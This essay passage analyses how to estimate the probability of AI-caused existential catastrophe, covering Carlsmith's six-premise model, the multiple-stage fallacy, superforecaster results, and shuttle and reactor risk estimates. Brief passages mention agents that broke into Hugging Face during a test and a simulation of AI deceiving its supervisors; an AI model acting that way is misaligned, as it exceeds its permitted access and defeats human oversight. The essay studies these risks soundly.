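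*Probing the Improbable* recommends allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. That doesn't make the estimate a finding either, because the size of the allowance is itself a guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

Carlsmith could accept much of this, since he claimed only that he believed his 5% estimate. The objection applies mostly to people who would cite the estimate as a reason for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor can place the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe because they are discussing what a government may impose. *AI Survival Stories* discusses what a person should believe, so it can ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. A sceptic might owe a better account of their confidence even if no government should act on Carlsmith's number.

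The argument gives no help to Bensinger, because his own figure of over 95% is a subjective judgement too.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They write that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that nobody can reliably estimate the costs and benefits of each policy either. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might reduce one danger and increase another.

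They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold and more observation wouldn't remove much of it.

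*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that anyone can mark off a category of speculative risks and then give it low priority. Calling a risk speculative describes the type of uncertainty but doesn't make the risk small. The asteroid supports the group's objection, because its risk was speculative in exactly this sense and 2% was still a good reason to keep measuring.

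Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect the AI risk to be small. They argue that companies test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would never be given a more important role. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a difficult case for this argument because they attacked an outside company during a test.

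Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is about people misusing AI. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for restrictions aimed at harms not yet demonstrated. They don't reopen the question of probabilities. *At a glance*, their index of their most important work, still lists the 2024 essay among the foundational ones.

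### Cowen's agnosticism and his demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had refused to argue about the number a year before Narayanan and Kapoor did. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw what it would bring, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and advises against arguing with the pessimists on their own terms. He thinks such arguing misleads people because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated future would hold together, so the longer people talk about the future, the more pessimistic they get. He concludes that society should "take the plunge".

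Tyler Cowen made a different complaint in *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, an April 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk is high, and neither GPT-4 nor the people he consulted could name one. If the risk were 99%, or even 30%, he wrote, somebody should be able to model how the catastrophe would come about. He conceded that the lack of a paper doesn't make the claims wrong. He repeated the demand on the podcast EconTalk, transcribed in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*: "Show us your models. Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those."

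Carlsmith had published his premises and probabilities two years earlier, but they would hardly have satisfied Cowen, who wanted models that people could test against data. A reader answered the challenge on the LessWrong version of that post with a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once they can deceive people better than people can supervise them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that both agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

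Cowen's two positions are only partly compatible. People who put the risk at 80% claim to know a lot about the future, and he can ask them to show how they know it without claiming to know anything himself. But if nobody can foresee the results of a new technology, no model could show that the risk is high, and asking for one is pointless. A careful model would also be the kind of long argument that he says creates an illusion of predictability. In March he advised people not to argue on the pessimists' terms, but by the EconTalk interview he was offering to discuss their assumptions, as Carlsmith had asked Bensinger to do. He has to decide whether a good enough model would change his mind.

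Cowen's argument from history is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* objected that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can predict the long-run effects of nuclear power. Whether AI systems will seek power is more like the question about the reactor. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, on the blog For Our Posterity, adds that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it are the ones now worried about controlling AI. Their success is some evidence that they understand the technology, though predicting what AI can do is different from predicting a catastrophe.

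### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will turn out well because it is completely uncertain. Alexander's own estimate of the risk was 33%, so he also expected humanity to survive, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning.

He couldn't tell how Cowen inferred safety from uncertainty, so he tested three possible lines of reasoning on an imaginary case in which an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching the Earth.

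Cowen might mean that disasters which kill everyone are rare, so the probability should stay low until someone makes a strong case for raising it. But nobody has a frequency for alien starships. For AI, one person can say that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity. Another can say that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, and get a rate near 100%. Picking a reference class is as hard as answering the original question. Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about this, but they draw opposite lessons from it.

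Or Cowen might be counting scenarios. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could be long dead, and they kill everyone in only one scenario out of a hundred. But anyone can lengthen the list by splitting the harmless scenarios into smaller ones, without making the starship any safer.

The last possibility is that a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

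Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who had other reasons for going ahead with AI. Cowen thought the long period of stability was ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that waiting might give China the lead. But these are reasons to think AI would be useful. They justify going ahead only if a catastrophe is unlikely enough, and Cowen says little about how likely one is except that it is uncertain.

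Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%, though at most one of them can be true. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which was his own complaint about counting scenarios. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support 50% any more than it supports "distant".

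### What a decision implies about the risk

A government that declines to name a probability still has to choose a policy. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $1,000 trillion is $1 trillion. A government that understands this and still rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states a number.

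With these invented figures, even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor find this alarming because, when the possible loss is enormous, a number that nobody can defend is enough to justify almost any policy.

They can answer that the calculation assumes the restriction would halve the risk. They think restrictions may well increase it, in which case no probability would justify them. They also don't regard an unjustified limit on freedom as just another harm to weigh in the calculation. We therefore can't infer an exact estimate of the risk from their refusal, but refusing does require some belief about what the restriction would do.

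### How low the bar should be

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, developed the paper from a preprint he wrote with Matthew Connolly. He was arguing against an editorial in *Nature*, not answering Cowen. The editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

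Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk. Leading AI researchers were warning of a far higher risk, and *Nature* had no comparable body of expertise on the other side. Price argues that anyone who dismisses the researchers' warnings has to be extremely sure, because wrongly dismissing them could kill everyone. He doesn't say that the researchers are right. He answers the complaint that the probabilities are rough by saying that risk managers often have only rough ones, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is an option.

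Price finds it reasonable to worry that someone could block any activity by inventing a terrible enough disaster, but he thinks this worry doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that he is relying on numbers they reject. Price can still say that a warning from many experts is evidence, even if their percentages are poor. That evidence is weaker if people joined the field because they already held these views.

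Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. One of Price's examples helps to reconcile them. In a criminal trial the burden falls on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. But the police need much less evidence to open an investigation than a court needs to convict. Similarly, a small but credible chance of catastrophe can justify research and monitoring without justifying a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks and set up early warning systems, so they and Price mostly agree about investigation.

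### Whether a critic who refuses numbers can call the risk low

Someone who says that nobody can estimate the risk can't also say that it is low, because "low" is an estimate too. Rejecting Carlsmith's 5% for lack of evidence leaves 0.01% and 50% equally unsupported.

Narayanan and Kapoor usually respect this. They say even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but that nobody can know. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report accidents. A government can adopt these without settling on a probability.

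They are less careful about restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. They could reply that they claim only that restrictions would raise the risk, and that someone can know the direction of a change without knowing the starting level. But this claim also needs evidence, and there is the same shortage of past cases and theory to support it.

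The difficulty is greatest with openly released models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful AI because it spreads the means of defence and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but they admit that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and staying ready to change course, which makes sense if loss of control is unlikely or would come with enough warning. People who think it likely and sudden would choose differently, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

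## Whether splitting a risk into steps distorts the total

When Bensinger called Carlsmith's 5% far too low, he first guessed that splitting the risk into stages had pushed the number down. If many-step models tend to err in one direction, a person can reasonably estimate the total directly and treat a large difference from the model's result as a sign that the model is wrong, without knowing which premise is at fault. Otherwise, the direct estimate is just another opinion, and probably a less careful one. Critics of many-step models call the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and their standard example is a forecast about an American election.

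### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, when Donald Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver argued in "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Trump would probably lose. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying the six chances gives 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, so he put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at roughly 2%.

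Trump won, but one surprise can't show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested the estimate better before the contest ended. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015, trying to collect delegates. The figures for the last two stages should have described a Trump who had already won early primaries, who would be a stronger candidate than Silver had believed in August.

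Correcting those two figures raises Trump's chance only to 4.6%, with 50% for each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together. Even this may overstate Yudkowsky's point, since people betting in March knew much more about Trump than that he had passed four stages. Someone could also accept the 74% and keep Silver's total by giving Trump about a 38% chance at each of the first four stages. So the markets are evidence that Silver got the later inputs wrong, but they don't show that his total was too low. The Alignment Forum entry also allows for this.

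*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) objects to Silver's total itself. Seventeen candidates were running, and all of them had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gives each of them a 1.6% chance, their chances add up to only 27%, which leaves a 73% chance that none of them is nominated. At least one candidate must have had a chance of about 6% or more, and Trump was ahead in the polls. Silver might have answered that the stages were harder for Trump than for his rivals. Still, this is a good objection to an output, and it doesn't depend on an opinion about any particular stage.

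Silver published his own account of the mistake in May 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought his main error was relying on "educated guesses" instead of a statistical model. He also thought that history offered too few similar candidates to justify such a low figure. In 2011 he had criticised experts for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would lose, and Cain dropped out a month later. Silver said he had "over-learned" that lesson. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) adds that Silver didn't think there was enough data for a formal model, because the modern nomination process goes back only to 1972.

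In these reports, Silver doesn't blame the multiplication. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam complain that he never explained what was wrong with the stages.

Silver suggested that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting figure. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang 2016), a reader explained where that range came from. Silver had counted six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom lost. A standard formula for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1/8 or 1/10. If about 11% was right, splitting the estimate into six stages had made Trump's chance look seven times too small. But Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site, doubted that Silver would have revised the figure if Trump had lost. Wang thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible.

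### Steps that tend to happen together

Yudkowsky describes several mistakes that make such products too small. People estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened, or they overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the total. This tempts a sceptic who wants a low total to add steps. He doesn't think overlooked routes contributed much to Silver's forecast.

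Ignoring earlier steps can distort the total enormously. Suppose a jar's jelly beans are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because once the first bean is blue, the rest must be. Someone who multiplied one third by itself 100 times would get a probability with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

Carlsmith avoids the simplest form of this mistake, since each of his figures assumes the earlier premises. But Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know to do this don't adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier steps happening. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that the adjustment should often be large, because if the first few steps on someone's list do happen, whatever led that person to the list was probably on the right track,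 and the later steps deserve more confidence.

Suppose a reader is considering two theories about five steps towards catastrophe. Each step is 95% likely on the pessimistic theory and 40% likely on the optimistic one. The reader gives the pessimistic theory a 25% chance of being right. Each step taken alone then has a probability of about 54%, and multiplying five such figures gives 4.5%. But each step that happens is evidence for the pessimistic theory, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 54% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 90%, and their product is 20%. Few people would think to assign 90% to a step that seems about 54% likely on its own.

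Carlsmith agreed with Soares about this and suggested common causes that might connect his own premises. AI might improve very fast once it reaches a certain level, governments and companies might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. But Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

He also told Soares that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the same worlds in which it disempowers everyone. Six months after Soares's comments appeared, Carlsmith put his total above 10%. Raising premise 5 from 40% to about 78% would be enough to explain that change. He didn't say this was the reason, but it is plausible, and if it was, he had corrected the kind of error his critics described.

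### The pull of moderate probabilities

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways to build a model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires every one of several conditions, so it can't be more likely than any of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as each of them. Soares's main worry is about what happens to both when people try to look reasonably uncertain. If someone gives each of *n* steps about 50%, and each figure already takes account of the steps before it, then

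P(conjunctive) = 1/2ⁿ and P(disjunctive) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Conjunctive total | Disjunctive total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

These totals depend on how someone divided the question into steps, not on what they know about the subject. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes this complaint about Silver's arbitrary choice of six stages. With four stages he would have given Trump a 6% chance, and with seven, less than 1%.

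Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the conjunctive totals for three and six steps, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worried that the model's structure had produced most of the answer. But if the structure alone determined the answer, Carlsmith's six-premise total should have been about an eighth of his three-premise total, and they are almost the same. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he wrote both versions and could have made one fit the other. Soares suspected that Carlsmith had added the shorter version in response to criticism of a draft.

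Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, and his quick answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiplied to 69%. He thought the real probability was higher than both totals, because some catastrophes would happen outside the premises and he expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them for longer.

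The drop from 77% to 69% is weaker evidence than it looks. Because Soares was certain that there would be strong incentives, the alignment premise is the same claim for him in both versions, yet he gave it 95% in one and 90% in the other. This accounts for about half of the drop. The rest comes from the final premise of the short version, which the long version divides into three. Soares gave the single premise 95%, and the three parts 95%, 95% and 100%. To keep the same total, he would have needed about 97.5% for each of the two parts he put at 95%, but he was choosing numbers in steps of five points. The test was also not blind, because he had predicted the result before calculating it.

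Soares's larger claim doesn't rely on that example. He gave 85% or more to every premise, while Carlsmith gave 40% to two of them. As Soares says, most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% must come from their different beliefs about AI. Soares expects powerful AI sooner, and he doubts that society would learn from a serious accident. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain why Carlsmith's inputs are somewhat too moderate, but it is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

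### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more things to go right

Carlsmith also wrote a version of his argument about how humanity might avoid catastrophe, but Soares didn't think this helped. In that version, any one of several things is enough to save humanity, so giving each a moderate probability raises the estimated chance of survival, just as moderate probabilities lower the estimated chance of catastrophe in the original.

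Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare his model with one in which survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things at once. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers and that he offered them only to show what such an argument looks like.

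Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that nobody should be certain that survival requires all three. A less competent research community might still succeed if the problem were easy enough. If humanity still has a 40% chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing, its overall chance is 22.5% plus 40% of the remaining 77.5%, or 53.5%.

So 22.5% is a lower bound on the chance of survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on the risk. A person who accepted both sets of inputs could conclude only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%.

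People who think the risk is high can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too. In a fictional dialogue about AI, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful for humans to correct, and that nobody can get all of them right on the first attempt. An optimist asks whether this is the fallacy in reverse. Suppose the true probability of some claim is 90%, and someone divides it into 24 claims that must all be true. If a listener gives each one 95% and treats them as independent, the total is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to give each claim about 99.6%, which most people would hesitate to do for even one claim.

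The optimist compares this with programs that make pictures. These programs exist, even though someone could have argued that they would never please anyone because they would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together and so on. They were possible because learning one of those things goes along with learning the others. A reader of the dialogue replied that developers didn't have to succeed on the first attempt, since the early programs made terrible pictures and nobody was hurt. That reply seems right, but it is a claim about AI and how much harm mistakes do. The pessimist needs a claim of that kind, because a long list of things that could go wrong doesn't by itself make failure likely.

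### Claims that really do have many parts

Carlsmith thinks splitting a claim into steps is sometimes justified. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The right way to judge this is to estimate the probability of each part and multiply. Someone who refused to do so, for fear of the multiple-stage fallacy, would have no good way to see how unlikely the prediction is. Carlsmith thinks arguments differ in how many separate things must be true for them to hold, and that a good model has one step for each of those things, without adding extra ones.

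If the steps have a common cause, he would make the cause a premise. In Trump's case, the cause might have been his unusual effectiveness as a campaigner. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave that a 20% chance, and put the chance of the nomination at 60% if it was true and 3% if it was not. The total is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.03, or 14.4%. The model's one main uncertainty is the one a forecaster most needed to think about. The model also includes a second route to the nomination, as Carlsmith says it should. The Effective Altruism Forum page makes a similar point about disasters, which may happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

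Dividing a claim too little can also mislead people, because a premise that sounds simple may contain several conditions. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active former student called Linda. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story about AI taking over the world could seem likely for the same reason, if people judge how well the details fit together and forget that each one has to be true. People who estimate the total risk directly may therefore put it too high, just as multiplying the probabilities of the steps may give a total that is too low.

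Carlsmith thinks that even a short version of the AI argument needs about three premises: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons, so he doesn't see three as an artificial number, and he feels the same about the six premises he uses. He thinks he and Soares disagree mainly because he gives more weight to good news on many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is and how well society corrects its mistakes, and the resulting doubts add up.

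Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had treated survival as the wrong kind. He also saw no sign that Carlsmith had the skill to push conditional probabilities far enough towards the extremes.

### Where multiplying steps has worked

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was a web page by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he included only one route to success because he could find no other realistic one. He also denies that he was looking for reasons to doubt cryonics. He says he wanted it to work, and had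 decided how high the chance would have to be for him to sign up before calculating it.

Kaufman admits that his first version had too many entries for "other" failures, which together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named. He also agrees that it is hard to imagine a surprising success properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly every later step more likely too. Adjusting some 30 figures to allow for this would be very difficult.

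Kaufman defends the method with the example of online businesses. A shop can estimate what share of its visitors will buy a product by multiplying the share who look at it, the share of those who put it in a basket and the share of those who pay. He says these estimates are much better than direct guesses at the final share. But the shop can count its customers, and at each step it counts only those who reached the previous one, so the shares are automatically conditional. The example is good evidence that multiplication works with measured inputs, but much weaker evidence that it works with inputs people have to imagine, like most of Carlsmith's.

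Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post passed on a more relevant report from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The participant said that the best forecasters there split questions into steps all the time and that their forecasts were accurate. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that skilled people can use the method on guesses as well as measurements.

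### The superforecasters' two totals

The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to judge Carlsmith's six premises in a study funded by Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own. Then they questioned one another on a shared platform and revised their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's answers to each question.

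| Premise | Median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The forecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had in 2021 and the last three much less likely. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then to keep control of them. (The 40% for premise 6 is partly an ethical judgement about whether losing control for ever would be so bad. With Carlsmith's 95% there, the product would be 0.5%.)

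Good Judgment also asked for the probability that all six premises are true, and the median answer was 1%, about five times the product of the medians. This looks like the effect that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which estimating the steps separately gives a lower number than judging the whole. Routes to catastrophe outside the premises can't explain the difference, because the question covered only cases in which all six hold.

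But a gap like this can appear even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each answer two questions and multiply their own answers correctly.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Cal | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The medians for the two questions multiply to 1%, but the median total is 8%, even though nobody has made a mistake. Ana and Ben each give one high answer, but to different questions, so the median for each question is a low answer. If Cal had answered 80% to both questions, the medians would have multiplied to 64%, and the median total would still have been 8%. Multiplying medians can therefore give a result that is too low or too high. It was too high for the earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose median answers multiply to roughly 9% but whose median total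 was 2%.

To find out whether splitting the risk lowered the superforecasters' totals, one has to compare each person's product with their direct judgement. Good Judgment tried to do this by explaining the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy and asking the forecasters whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith quoted this question when he announced the results but gave no tally of the answers, so we can't tell from the two published totals whether splitting the risk had this effect.

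A reviewer may have calculated their stated total from their inputs rather than judged it directly. Among the earlier reviewers, Aschenbrenner, Wallace, Thorstad and the anonymous engineer all gave totals that match the product of their own inputs after rounding. Kokotajlo's total was higher than the product of his inputs, but he was already worried that splitting a risk into stages pushes the total down.

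Even if splitting the risk into steps explains the whole gap between 0.2% and 1%, the direct estimate of 1% is still only a fifth of Carlsmith's 5%, and the study doesn't support Bensinger's much higher estimate. The forecasters also answered a question with fewer steps. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. That is higher than 1%, but it covers 130 more years, so we can't attribute the difference to having fewer steps.

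A forecaster whose step-by-step estimates multiply to 0.2%, but who would directly have said 1%, has given inconsistent estimates. Fairly small increases in the last three medians, from 25%, 5% and 40% to 42%, 8.4% and 67%, would remove the inconsistency. Lowering the direct estimate to 0.2% would also remove it. To choose, the forecaster has to judge whether it is more likely that the conditional probabilities were too low or that 1% was a vague way of saying "very unlikely". People rarely distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.2% when they judge a whole story at once, so the direct estimate is a poor check on totals this small, though it is a better one when the two totals are 5% and 50%.

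A fairer experiment would have people estimate the total risk before they see any premises, then have some of them estimate it again in three steps and others in six. If six steps reliably produced lower totals than three, and both were lower than the first estimates, the critics would have good evidence that splitting lowers totals. They would still need to show that the first estimates were more accurate.

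## Whether anything outside the model bears on its conclusion

A direct estimate of a risk can correct a step-by-step estimate only if it uses information that the steps leave out. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will last a thousand years, and then two bridges of the same design collapse in one winter. People can doubt the engineer's estimate before anyone finds the error in the calculation. Critics of two famous engineering estimates had this kind of evidence.

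### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

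That comparison makes the managers' number look silly, but the evidence against it came from other rockets. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Every shuttle launch used two such rockets, which doubles the risk. Anyone who believed the managers therefore had to explain why the shuttle was hundreds of times safer than Feynman thought the technology allowed.

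NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no people, and that with a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also appealed to past successes, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight has a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the 24 flights before Challenger could not support a figure of 1 in 100,000.

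Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The managers' figure implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle by then, and the engineers' figure implied a 22% chance, so the accident supported the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 900 to 1. The fleet lost one more shuttle, Columbia, before it retired in 2011 after 135 flights, an overall rate of about one loss in 68 flights.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned in 30 years. According to a press account on collectSPACE, its study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Those figures could be too high, because the shuttle got through its first 24 flights, and at those rates it had only about a 7% chance of doing so.

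Feynman also examined the rubber seals in the boosters, which hot gas had damaged on earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had expected no erosion. The record of other rockets was enough to show that the managers' overall estimate was wrong, but NASA had to examine the parts to know what to fix.

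### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used a model somewhat like Carlsmith's, but far larger. A team of 60 people spent three years tracing thousands of sequences of failures that could melt the fuel in an American reactor. They estimated the probability of each sequence and combined these probabilities into a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

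The operating record was too short to confirm a figure that low. Commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none had melted down. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing no meltdowns.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. Giving reactor operators no credit for improvising in an emergency pushed the figure up, while dealing poorly with events that disable several safety systems at once pushed it down. The group was certain only that the study's team had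 understated its uncertainty. One member, von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, an American television programme, later asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though no one could measure whether they were. He said that was exactly right. His group had rejected the precision of the total without proposing another total or claiming to know whether it was too high or too low. Someone could take the same position on Carlsmith's 5%.

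The industry's side read the evidence differently. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* conceded that the study's range of error was too small by a factor of 13, but concluded that the study's risk estimates were most likely 12 times too high.

The commission disavowed the study's executive summary in early 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the study's reputation. The team had named small leaks of coolant and mistakes by operators as important causes of meltdowns, and both had happened in the accident. So the model was right about which causes mattered, even though its overall risk estimate was in doubt.

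*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared such models with the later record. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each damaged Fukushima reactor counts separately. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of such accidents is less than one, and the chance of three or more is about 1% to 4%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's own range, the expected number is about three.

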